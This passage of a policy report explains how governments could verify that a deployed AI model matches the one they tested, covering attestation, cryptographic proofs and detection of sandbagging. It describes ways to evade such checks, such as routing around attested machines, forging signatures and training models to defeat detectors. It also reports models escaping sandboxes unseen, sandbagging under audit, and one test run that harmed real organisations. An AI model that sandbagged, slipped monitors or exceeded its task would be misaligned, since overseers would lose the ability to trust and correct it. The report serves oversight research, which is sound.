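The comparison puts most of the older tests at a disadvantage because they were built for services where the customer controls the settings. But CertClaim's evidence also did badly when Lu and colleagues compared it with only the default configuration, leading to false accusations in 68.6 percent of honest audits of Qwen3.5-27B, against 1.4 percent with the full list. Across the open models, using four times as many tasks raised the average false-accusation rate in this default-only comparison from 23.7 to 37.0 percent, because a larger sample makes it clearer that an honest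 service isn't using the default settings.

CertClaim also detects partial swaps better than the Gao test did. One batch of tasks exposed the substitute in 88 to 100 percent of audits when it received half the traffic, and in 71 to 100 percent when it received about a quarter, depending on the claimed model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), a study of 16 models, estimates what share of the traffic a reseller has swapped.

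CertClaim's main misses were models that blended the claimed weights with those of a closely related model. When the related model contributed a quarter or less, the blend could change the agent's behaviour less than the permitted settings did, and every test failed to detect it. An access agreement that permits a wide range of configurations would therefore make small substitutions harder to detect.

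This approach would require the developer to declare its permitted configurations before launch, and the government to collect answers from each configuration in the few days testers usually get. For closed models, Lu and colleagues took their reference answers from a commercial gateway. That can work for checking a reseller, but a government checking the developer needs reference answers from the same model it tested.

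No outside query test can prove a model's identity if the provider recognises the tester. Ristea and Mavroudis therefore recommend using such tests to notice unintended changes, and using hardware attestation for regulatory decisions.

### Recomputing answers on trusted hardware

With more help from the developer, an inspector can check answers the service has already given. The developer logs the service's requests and answers. The inspector picks some at random, runs the same inputs through the approved weights on trusted hardware, and compares the results. The developer must commit to its records before it knows which ones the inspector will choose, as with missile inspections under New START.

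Karvonen and colleagues handle random sampling by having the service and the inspector share the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws. If both use the same weights, settings and seed, more than 98 percent of the tokens match exactly. For tokens that don't match, the method measures how far the service's token was from the one the inspector's copy would have chosen. It detected heavy compression, down to four bits per weight, almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting subtler compression of the model's working memory typically required 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The inspector can also process a finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster than generating it.

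Hardware differences still make changes harder to detect. In one of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested, their standard score could reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the inspector's equipment matched the provider's, but not when they accepted several types of chip and setup as honest.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) argues that inspectors needn't accept any rounding differences between runs, because these look random only when the inspector doesn't know the conditions. When the chip type, software, number format, division of work between chips and batch size were all fixed, repeated runs matched to the last bit, even on chips rented from two different companies. The exception was some compressed models whose software added numbers in an unpredictable order. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary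 processors that reproduced the exact rounding of several Nvidia chips, so an inspector may not need the same hardware. Most of the required records rarely change. The batch size does change, but logging it takes only one whole number per processing step.

If this works on the largest commercial systems, the comparison becomes pass or fail. Cankaya ran the complete emulation on a small model. The tests used publicly available models and software, so developers with private software would have to disclose much more about it.

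Either way, the inspector needs the inputs, settings and logs, plus either the weights or access to a place where they can run. The inputs may include customers' private conversations. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that the provider record hashes of the model's intermediate results, and that the client recompute selected parts inside a sealed area of a chip. This would limit what the client sees, but the client would have to trust the chip.

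### How many checks are enough?

Nuclear inspectors face the same question when they check a store of containers. If d of the N containers are substitutes and the inspector checks n at random, the chance of missing any particular substitute is 1 − n/N, and the chance of missing all of them is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the risk the inspector will accept, gives n = N(1 − β^(1/d)).

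If 5 of the 100 items in a store are substitutes and the inspector accepts a 5 percent risk of missing them all, the number of items to check is n = 100 × (1 − 0.05^(1/5)) = 45.07, which rounds up to 46, or nearly half the store.

A popular AI service handles so many sessions that the total hardly matters. If it sends a fraction f of them to another model, the chance that n random checks include at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n, the same formula as for overloaded missiles. For a 95 percent chance, the numbers are:

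| Share of sessions sent to another model | Random checks needed | False alarms expected at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 |

In the middle row, the inspector can expect to encounter about three swapped sessions and get about three false alarms. An honest service would also produce at least one alarm 95 percent of the time, so a single alarm would not show that a model was swapped. The inspector would have to recheck the flagged sessions with a stricter test or use a method with far fewer false alarms. Exact recomputation is attractive because an honest, well-documented service should produce almost no mismatches.

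A test can also miss a swapped session that is in the sample. If it catches only half of the swapped sessions it examines, the number of checks needed rises from 299 to 598. Most of the statistical tests need hundreds of answers or thousands of tokens to produce a conclusive result, and one short session may not supply them.

Random checks are least useful against a substitution that affects very few people. If a developer gave one session in a million a more capable or less restricted model than the one the government tested, an inspector would need about three million checks for a 95 percent chance of coming across it.

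## Can cryptography and secure hardware prove which model is running?

A developer that recognises the tester's questions can defeat any check based on the model's answers. Hardware attestation avoids this problem because the chip running the model signs a statement of what it has loaded. A cryptographic proof of inference (running a trained model to get an answer) also avoids it, by showing mathematically that a particular answer came from particular weights. Attestation is cheap and already on sale, but the inspector has to trust the chip. A cryptographic proof removes that requirement but takes dozens of times as long to produce as the answer itself.

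### How attestation works

Attestation takes place in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip whose memory stays encrypted, so even the machine's owner can't read or alter it. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and issues certificates that let anyone check the chip's signatures.

While the government still has the model for testing, the developer first computes separate hashes of the weights, the software that runs them, and the settings, such as the system prompt and filters. Giving these hashes to the government commits the developer to those files. Settings can be short enough for someone to guess and check against the hash, so the developer adds a long random number to them before hashing.

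At deployment, the chip measures what it loads. It hashes each piece of software before running it and adds the result to a running total, called the measurement:

new measurement = H(old measurement ‖ H(next piece of software))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. Software that loads later can add to the total but can't reset it, so it can't erase the trace of a tampered component. The last measured component reads the weights and settings into the sealed memory and hashes them there. The verifier can rely on those hashes because the measurement covers the software that computed them.

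The verifier then sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the chip signs everything together:

signature = Sign(chip's secret key, m ‖ w ‖ s ‖ n)

In this formula, m is the measurement, w and s are the hashes of the weights and settings, and n is the nonce. Without the nonce, a developer could save one good report and resend it for every request.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the verifier: the signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match an approved value, and the nonce must be the one just sent. For an access agreement, the verifier would also compare w and s with the values from the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes this comparison as a way for countries to confirm that a rival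 deployed the model it submitted for evaluation.

### From test to update

Suppose a government tests a model in March with its filters off, and the developer releases it in April. The shortened hashes in this table are invented:

| Date | What the developer does | Weights | Software | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Lends the model for testing, filters off | 7c1e | 40ab | 93d2 |
| 1 April | Releases it with filters on | 7c1e | 40ab | d05f |
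| 20 April | Makes one filter stricter | 7c1e | 40ab | b81c |
| 15 May | Trains the model further | 2f66 | 40ab | b81c |

On 1 April the verifier finds the same weights with different settings, as both sides expected. The developer would have declared the new settings and their hash before launch. On 20 April the developer declares another hash, and the government needs to recheck only the safeguards. On 15 May the hash of the weights changes, and the verifier can't tell from it whether the model had an extra day of training or is a completely different model.

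The sealed environment can document how a changed model is related to the original if the developer makes the change inside it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes this for compression. The developer loads the original model, agreed software compresses it, and the chip signs a statement containing the hashes of both versions. According to the paper, a similar step could cover further training. A developer could then also use this method to make the test version without trained refusals, and the government would have a record of how that version is related to the released one. The record would show which procedure the developer ran, but not how much the model's abilities changed, so a significant update would still need a new test.

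Scher and Thiergart suggest extending the same record into an audit trail that a developer could use to show that a model had changed only slightly between testing and release. They add that protecting the trail would require securing all the hardware, firmware and software beneath it.

### What a valid report can miss

The signature covers only what went into the measurement. If a switch that turns a feature on or off is outside the measurement, an operator can change what the software does while every hash stays the same. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized such gaps. Gloria Z thinks they may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, because exploiting them doesn't require breaking any cryptography. A careless method of hashing the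 weights could also give two quite different models the same hash.

Filters often run on separate servers. A report from the chip running the model doesn't cover them, so the developer could loosen a filter without affecting the report. To make such a change detectable, the developer would have to run the filter in the same sealed environment as the model or in a separate attested environment.

Routing is harder to verify. The developer's software decides which machine answers each request, and it could send the inspector to an attested machine and the public to unattested ones, which produce no evidence. According to Gloria Z, the operator of an attested machine could also start a second sealed environment on it with a different model, and neither environment could detect the other.

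Schnabl and colleagues address part of this by having the chip sign every reply together with the prompt, the model's hash and its test result. If customers' apps, rather than an inspector, checked the signatures and rejected unsigned replies, the developer would have to use attested machines for every reply to those customers. Some commercial designs also hide who is sending a request, which makes it harder to treat one user differently. None of this covers a model that the developer uses only internally. To rule out such a model, an inspector would need an account of what all the developer's chips were doing.

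### Who has to be trusted

The *Trust & Threat Model* from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, sets out who has to trust whom. The cloud operator has to start the machines correctly and keep them running, but it never sees the unencrypted weights. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* explains that the model arrives encrypted and that a separate service releases the key only after the machine passes attestation.

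NVIDIA also lists threats the system does not protect against, including physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing that give away secrets), a corrupt administrator of the service that releases the keys, and malicious software supplied by the model's provider. The last matters most here, because in an access agreement the model's provider is the party under inspection. NVIDIA designed the system to protect a developer from its cloud company, but a government needs protection from the developer. The government would therefore have to review the developer's software, or have someone it trusts do so, and confirm that the reviewed code produces the approved measurement.

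The chip maker has the most power to deceive, and it sells to the companies under inspection. Gloria Z notes that anyone who holds the maker's signing keys, or can certify new ones, could sign a report for any model without having a chip.

Somebody must also keep the list of approved measurements and check reports against it. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes an encrypted service from the Canadian developer that uses Intel's attestation service. On machines with Intel processors, Intel would both make the chip and check its reports. A government could avoid this by running its own verifier. It could do less about the closed-source firmware that Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges. Attestation shows that this firmware is genuine and which version is running, but outsiders can't inspect it.

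A sealed chip has to satisfy both the government and the developer, just as the information barrier for warheads has to satisfy both sides. Rival governments could build a barrier together, but AI chips come finished from a company that neither the government nor the developer controls. Choosing chips at random would help if a few were rigged, but not if someone stole a signing key, because the thief could forge signatures without a rigged chip.

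Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on chips from several manufacturers, so that each reader can decide which report to believe. This makes a false result harder to pass off as genuine, but it puts the model's weights at greater risk, because a flaw in any one type of chip could leak them.

### Attestation in 2026

When Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024, confidential computing (running software in sealed environments) worked on only one NVIDIA H100 chip at a time. This was a serious obstacle because the most capable models need many chips. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between chips, and NVIDIA advertises that its Vera Rubin system extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors. The inspector then needs one trustworthy report covering dozens of parts, which NVIDIA engineers still described as a challenge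 at the CC Summit (2026) in June.

Estimates of how much the protection slows a model down vary widely:

| Study | Chip | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8% |
| *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) | H100 | 17.7% and 21.1%, for two models |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 (Blackwell) | 1–3% with well-tuned software, 30–40% without |

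Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. They traced much of the slowdown to the commands that the main processor sends to the AI chip. Encryption increased the time for each command from about 3.5 to 15.7 microseconds. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. When they recorded the commands in advance and sent them as a single batch, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Differences in software and models probably also explain much of the disagreement between the two H100 studies. Training slowed more, by 10 to 13 percent on eight chips. Speed is therefore no longer a good reason for a developer to refuse attestation.

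Several companies already sell or use the technology. Google Cloud rents out machines that attest both the main processor and the AI chip. Bicakci describes a Microsoft service with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. An access agreement would need something close to this. Apple, WhatsApp and Google use sealed environments in consumer products, and Anthropic has published a design with the security firm Irregular. These companies mainly want to show customers that nobody can read their data. Gloria Z argues that governments could build on the same technology, so commercial demand would pay for much of it.

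Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for safety testing. The auditor sends encrypted test code and questions to the sealed environment, and the developer sends the encrypted model. The chip runs the tests and signs the result along with the hashes of the model, code and questions, and a public log stores this signed record. When the developer later deploys a model, the sealed environment checks its hash against the log and runs it only if the hash matches.

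The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's sealed environments ran only on ordinary processors, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an AI chip without protection. The same model produced 2.04 tokens a second on the same number of unprotected processor cores, so sealing caused little of that difference. Sealing roughly doubled the price, from $2.61 to $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, because the sealed version needed a larger machine. The prototype shows that the sequence of steps works, but not that it works for a model spread across many chips.

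In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on some chips. Makers have since encrypted more of the connections inside their machines, but NVIDIA's documentation still lists physical attacks as something it does not protect against. Software flaws are easier to deal with, because an attestation report includes the firmware version and a verifier can reject machines that lack the latest fixes. Gloria Z considers cameras and locked cages a deterrent in ordinary data centres, but expects a state with its own machines to extract keys fairly easily. A developer with its own data centre has the same physical access, though probably less skill at breaking chips and more to lose if an employee reveals the tampering. Relying on keys from several parties would make reports harder to forge.

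### Proving an answer instead of a machine

To prove cryptographically which model produced an answer, the developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, W. It then proves that y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, y is the answer, F is the model's exact calculation, and r is the seed for its random choices. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing else about the weights.

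Checking a calculation can take much less computation than repeating it. Most of a model's computation consists of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer says that multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the one with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies the second matrix by them to get (65, 87). Multiplying the first matrix by (65, 87) gives (239, 543). Multiplying the developer's answer by 1 and 10 also gives (239, 543), so the answer passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50, the last figure would have been 553 and the answer would have failed.

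For matrices with n rows and columns, this check takes about n² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about n³. The check works because the developer must fix its answer before learning the random numbers, just as the host of a warhead inspection had to prepare its detectors before the coin toss. Practical systems combine many such checks with commitments, so the verifier never needs the weights.

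The technique has improved quickly:

| System | Model (number of weights) | Proving time on one chip | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 (7 billion) | 388 seconds for one run | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick (400.7 billion) | About 111 tokens a second, in stretches of 1,024 | Yes |

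The zkLLM time comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and the other figures come from Solberg's *Sable* (2026). FlashProve is Anthropic's system, and its model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for any one token, so the work is lighter than the total number of weights suggests. Solberg calculates that Sable needs 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM. As recently as April 2026, Bicakci called such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of weights.

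The two newest systems are Sable and FlashProve. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stopped, but it leaks a little information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would completely reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it proves only the most likely next token after a given text.

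Both systems also require a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, because rounding differences between chips would make the proof fail. Sable's whole-number version picked the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. The developer would have to serve the whole-number version to the public for the proof to apply to the model people use.

Proving every answer would take too much computing power. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to produce it. Song (2026) reports in *FlashProve-Next* that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary commercial setup takes to read the same text. A developer serving millions of people can't buy fifty times as many chips, but it could prove a sample of its answers. Solberg prices a proof of a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents. At that price, 299 checks would cost about $19 and would probably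 catch a swap affecting 1 percent of sessions.

Proving a frontier model's output would take more computation, especially for long tasks. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run in its simulated network attacks. At Sable's speed, proving a run of that length would take one chip about 26 days, not counting the extra work that longer texts require.

Sampling with proofs also closes the routing gap. The inspector can use the service as an ordinary customer and later ask for proof of the answers it received. If the answers came from another model, the developer can't produce a valid proof, whichever machine it used. The agreement would have to treat a missing proof as a failed check. Song objects that today's services don't calculate in whole numbers, so an honest provider sometimes couldn't prove its own answer.

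Song, an independent researcher, proposes leaving the service unchanged and checking random pieces of its calculation, with an allowance for rounding. If half the work is false, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 1 in 2^105. The chance must be this small because the samples are chosen using the provider's own records, so a cheating provider could alter the records slightly and try again. Song assumes up to 2^64 attempts. The method takes 105 samples from each of three kinds of work, or 315 in all. If an outsider supplies the random seed, 153 samples are enough to meet a less strict target.

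At Song's default setting, a provider could falsify just under half of the work behind every answer and still pass. Lowering that share to 10 percent takes 2,073 samples and 6.6 times the computing resources for the proof. The default would catch a developer that sent a whole session to another model, but it could miss one that mixed two models within an answer. Song has tested the method mostly on small models. With an outside seed, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

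Companies are starting to sell proofs as well. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a start-up called Attestable launched in August with $20 million in funding. The first version of its system handles up to about 16,000 tokens and also relies on whole-number arithmetic.

### Hardware built for inspection

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, which adds separate security hardware to AI chips. One or more chips would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor", which all data going in or out would pass through. This processor could sign statements about what the chips had run. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate circuit would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the chips by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so that rival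 governments could inspect it.

FlexHEG could also deal with servers that never attest. The guarantee processor could encrypt the weights before they left the enclosure, so that only other approved enclosures could decrypt them and a copy on an ordinary server would be useless. But this works only if the developer trained the model inside such enclosures, since a developer with an unencrypted copy can run it anywhere. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, though they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be.

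A network tap requires fewer changes to existing equipment. It records a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, so that an inspector can check whether the traffic fits the work the developer declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests analysing the recordings in a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that the inspector supplies and operates in a room the host guards. The host controls what leaves the room, if necessary by blocking radio signals. The inspector could also rerun logged requests there on the approved weights, without relying on the developer's chips.

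This arrangement resembles the inspector-supplied box for warheads, with the inspector responsible for the machine and the host for the walls around it. The host might still fear that the taps are spying devices, so Baker and colleagues would let it scan them, keep them off the internet and dismantle a random sample.

### How close is this to being usable?

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of matching a tested model to a deployed one as medium and estimated that it would take one to four years, or until November 2028 at the latest. They considered the problem solved in principle and the technology "very close" to ready for production, but they didn't know whether existing chips could be made secure enough. Companies have since largely removed the limits on speed and size, but the doubt about security remains. MIRI's *Summary*, which restated their report in March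 2026, repeats that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

They were more optimistic about one form of flexHEG, which they thought engineers could design and test in less than two years and then fit to existing chips. Baker and colleagues agree that separate devices could be fitted to existing chips, but they list several problems that researchers had yet to solve in 2025:

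| Approach | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Identifying the software, weights and data when the owner may have disguised them |
| | Checking that a finished chip matches its published design |
| | Developing open, thoroughly vetted security designs and getting chip makers to adopt them |
| Network taps | Confirming from recorded traffic that a group of chips did only the declared work |
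| | Designing and manufacturing suitable taps |
| | Building trusted clusters that both sides can guard |

Baker and colleagues are most doubtful about the chips' own security features. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these features in 2024. Chipmakers can't repair most hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, determined cheats will be able to get around checks built into AI chips.

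Harack (2026) judges in *AI Verification* that confidential computing is probably good enough to start with for commercial models, but not for state secrets. This is compatible with Baker and colleagues' assessment, because they are concerned with governments that would spend heavily to deceive each other, while Harack starts with companies and the bodies that oversee them.

A voluntary access agreement is closer to Harack's case. Governments could ask for attestation now, and it would catch the most common mismatches, such as an outdated checkpoint or a compressed copy under the same name. A developer willing to tamper with its own servers might still defeat it. Inspectors could make tampering riskier by also recomputing a random sample of customers' answers on trusted hardware.

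## Can testers tell when a model's abilities have been held back?

Attestation can prove that a government tested the same weights the public later uses, but it can't prove that the testers saw everything those weights can do.

### Three causes of a misleading score

A model's test score may understate its abilities. The developer may have supplied a weaker checkpoint or a restrictive setting. The testers may have done too little to draw out the model's abilities, leaving an "elicitation gap" between the score they got and the best score the model could reach. Or the model may have underperformed because somebody trained it to fail tests or because it learned to do so during ordinary training.

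A government would respond differently in each case. It would accuse the developer of breaking the agreement, give its own testers more time, or warn a developer that may be just as misled as the government. These are the results that would point to each cause:

| Check | Weaker version supplied | Poor elicitation | Model underperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare hashes with the released model | Weights or settings differ | Both match | Both match |
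| Give the model better prompts, tools and more time | Score stays below the released model's | Score keeps rising | Score changes little or unpredictably |
| Train the model briefly on the task | Modest gain | Modest gain, sometimes a large one | Often a large gain |
| Disguise the task as ordinary work | No change | No change | Score may rise |

The table shows tendencies, and a model can have more than one of these problems. A developer that trained the released weights to fail tests would produce the results in the last column, but would be as much to blame as one that swapped checkpoints.

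Refusals also lower a score, but testers can at least see them. In December 2026 AISI reported on whether a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2, with safeguards off, could break out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without setting off a monitor. The model still refused in 64 percent of runs, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). When it tried to escape from the least protected sandbox, it succeeded undetected 45 percent of the time. If it refused equally often there, counting refusals as failures would have reduced that figure to about 16 percent.

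Removing safeguards for a test also creates risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an AISI test of Mythos 5 without the hacking safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

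### Comparing results with the developer's

Asking the developer how the model did on the same test is probably the cheapest check. Suppose the developer reports that its model solved 60 percent of 200 tasks, and the government's testers got 48 percent on 200 tasks of the same kind. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by luck, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 200) = 0.049

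or about 5 points. Luck alone would produce a gap of 12 points or more less than 2 percent of the time. With only 50 tasks on each side it would do so more than 20 percent of the time, so small tests can't settle much.

The testers could look for the cause of a real gap by running the developer's prompts and tools on their own copy of the model. If the score rises to 60 percent, the testers' elicitation caused the gap. If it stays at 48 percent, they should check whether they have the same version the developer tested. Matching scores are less informative, because the model may recognize both the developer's test and the government's as tests and underperform on both.

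Testers can also predict a score from earlier models. Suppose a developer trained three models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and they solved 10, 25 and 50 percent of the tasks. The odds of success tripled at each step, from 1 to 9, to 1 to 3, to even. If that continues, the next model's odds will be 3 to 1, a score of 75 percent, so a score of 45 percent would need an explanation. In 2023, OpenAI predicted part of GPT-4's performance on programming problems in a similar way, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power.

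A scaling curve can give testers a reason to investigate, but little more. The developer supplies most of the data, and new training methods can change the slope. If every model in the series underperformed, the curve would be too low. The method is weakest in the case that probably worries governments most, when a model suddenly becomes much better at something dangerous, because the model could hide the whole improvement and still score what the curve predicts.

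### START's rules on missile test data

American and Soviet negotiators had a similar problem with missile tests. During a test flight, a missile broadcasts telemetry, which consists of measurements of how its parts are working. The country testing the missile needs this data to improve it, but the other country can record the broadcast to work out what the missile can do. A country could encrypt the broadcast to hide the results of a test, even when the other country could watch the flight.

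The SALT II treaty of 1979 banned the deliberate denial of telemetry from missile tests when it would impede verification. But the treaty did not specify which data the other side needed, so the country conducting the test decided what to encrypt, as the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) explains. START I, signed in 1991, imposed a general ban on encrypting the data and required the two sides to exchange tapes of it.

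The official commentary on these rules, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts as *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*, shows how thoroughly the negotiators closed off ways to hide data:

- The side that flew the missile had 50 days to hand over tapes containing everything it had broadcast. It also had to explain how the data were encoded and how to convert the key numbers into physical quantities, such as the acceleration of each stage.
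- Each side could encrypt data from retired types of missile, and from no more than two flights a year of one current type. Even then, it could encrypt only data about the front section, after separation. It could never encrypt data about how the stages worked.
- Radio signals can't get through the hot gas around a warhead cone as it re-enters the atmosphere, so a missile could record those measurements on board. Where possible, it also had to broadcast measurements from before and after, which helped the other side check that the tape was genuine.
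- The side supplying a tape had to identify any gaps and explain them if it could. The recipient then had 45 days to complain, and the supplier had 30 days to explain or send a better copy. Either side could take an unresolved complaint to the treaty's joint commission.

An access agreement could adopt much of this. A developer that shares only a headline score withholds the underlying data, as a country does when it encrypts its telemetry. To interpret the score, the government needs the full transcripts and the prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts used to produce them. The agreement could list what the developer may black out and set a deadline for explaining missing runs.

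Under START, each side could compare the other's missile-test tapes with what its own antennas had picked up. A government has no independent recording of a developer's internal tests, so it would have to repeat a sample of them. START also let each side decide which measurements to make on board its missiles. The same freedom in an access agreement would let a developer skip a revealing test, so the agreement should name the tests the developer must run.

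The United States and Russia exchanged less telemetry under New START. During negotiations, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported that telemetry was delaying agreement because Russia no longer wanted to be required to share it. The final rules, published by the US Department of Defense, excluded data from the warhead cones. For 2012, the two countries exchanged data on one launch each, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Land and Sea Exchange*. The Congressional Research Service attributes the lighter verification system to the new treaty's different limits and to better relations between the two countries.

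### AISI's auditing game

Comparing results can't reveal a model that underperforms for everyone. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), an AISI study with outside partners, tested whether skilled people could recognise such a model.

A "red team" prepared five models. Two failed certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, which let the organisers measure how much ability was hidden in each. The other three had no hidden abilities, but the red team gave two of them distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A "blue team" of three or four people, who did not know how the models had been prepared, had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internals, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

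To win, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 percent or more for both sandbaggers and at 50 percent or less for every honest model. Its estimates were:

| Model | What it was | Before training access | After training access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
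| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Random guessing would average two and a half. The scoring rules probably encouraged the team to exaggerate its confidence, but it was badly wrong about which models to trust. After the first phase, it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

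Cedar was hard to catch because it imitated a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Yew was a copy of that weaker model, padded to appear larger. The blue team had an unmodified copy of the weaker model as a trusted reference, but still found Yew's failures suspicious because it expected a larger model to do better. An AI agent reading transcripts for the team found Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on one test suspicious because it was so close to half.

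Changing the prompts did not help much either. The blue team tried 16 standing instructions, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, but many raised the honest models' scores as much as the sandbaggers'. In an easier practice game, the team caught one of two sandbaggers by reading the model's answers, and it accused no honest model. The team's methods can therefore catch crude attempts.

### Signs in the answers

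Psychologists who check whether patients are faking an impairment use multiple-choice tests. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right by guessing. A score below 15 would happen by luck less than 1 percent of the time, so it suggests the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) checked whether small models that had been told to do badly would score worse than chance. They tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers, so the test missed them. An unusual preference for one position might be a clue, but a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), concedes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal pattern of answer positions.

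In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested how well detection works when the people hiding a model's ability know how the detector works. They trained small models to fail school maths problems when the prompt indicated an audit. In an early version, accuracy fell from 54 percent to 2 percent. A detector that compared the text of the answers could tell audited from ordinary ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.978).

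The team then retrained the model twice to remove the signs the detector was picking up. The detector's AUC fell to 0.560, close to guessing, while the model still underperformed when audited. Seven of eight further retrainings also produced models that sandbagged, and the detector missed all seven. Each retraining took minutes on one machine. The experiment used small models and one narrow skill, but a developer set on deception would have far more resources. A government should therefore not rely on a text detector that the developer can train against.

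### Recovering the ability by training

The blue team in AISI's game did better once it could train the models. For each task it tried, it repeatedly trained the suspected model on one correct solution written by a stronger model. A single example should teach a model little new, but it may be enough to bring out an ability the model already has.

Training restored Cedar's full performance, so the team raised its estimate to 96 percent. The team ran out of time before training Oak on hacking tasks. Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Judging by its score with the secret trigger, Oak's score had been held down by only about 13 points. Much of the gain therefore came from drawing out ability that testing would have missed even if nothing had been held back.

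A jump in scores after training is weak evidence of sandbagging on its own, because honest models improved too. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. Most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way and they could copy the winning moves.

Removing the underperformance through training proved easier than detecting it. A government can judge how dangerous a model is from its score after this training. It needs to know why the earlier score was low only if it wants to accuse someone of holding back the model's abilities. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this kind of training as a precaution.

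The training has to be on the task where the model may be holding back. Training on other tasks helped recover Cedar's broadly hidden abilities but was ineffective against sandbagging confined to one task. For a dangerous skill, testers therefore need at least one correct example, perhaps from a specialist. Testers can write a working attack on a known software flaw, but not a solution to a problem nobody has solved.

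The training conditions also affect whether a model's abilities recover. Soopal and colleagues trained one of their sandbaggers on 50 correct solutions that did not contain the sign of an audit, and its score under audit fell from 4 percent to 1 percent. The result probably differs from AISI's because the model got no practice at answering correctly when it recognised an audit. Testers should train a model with the same prompts and format that they use to test it.

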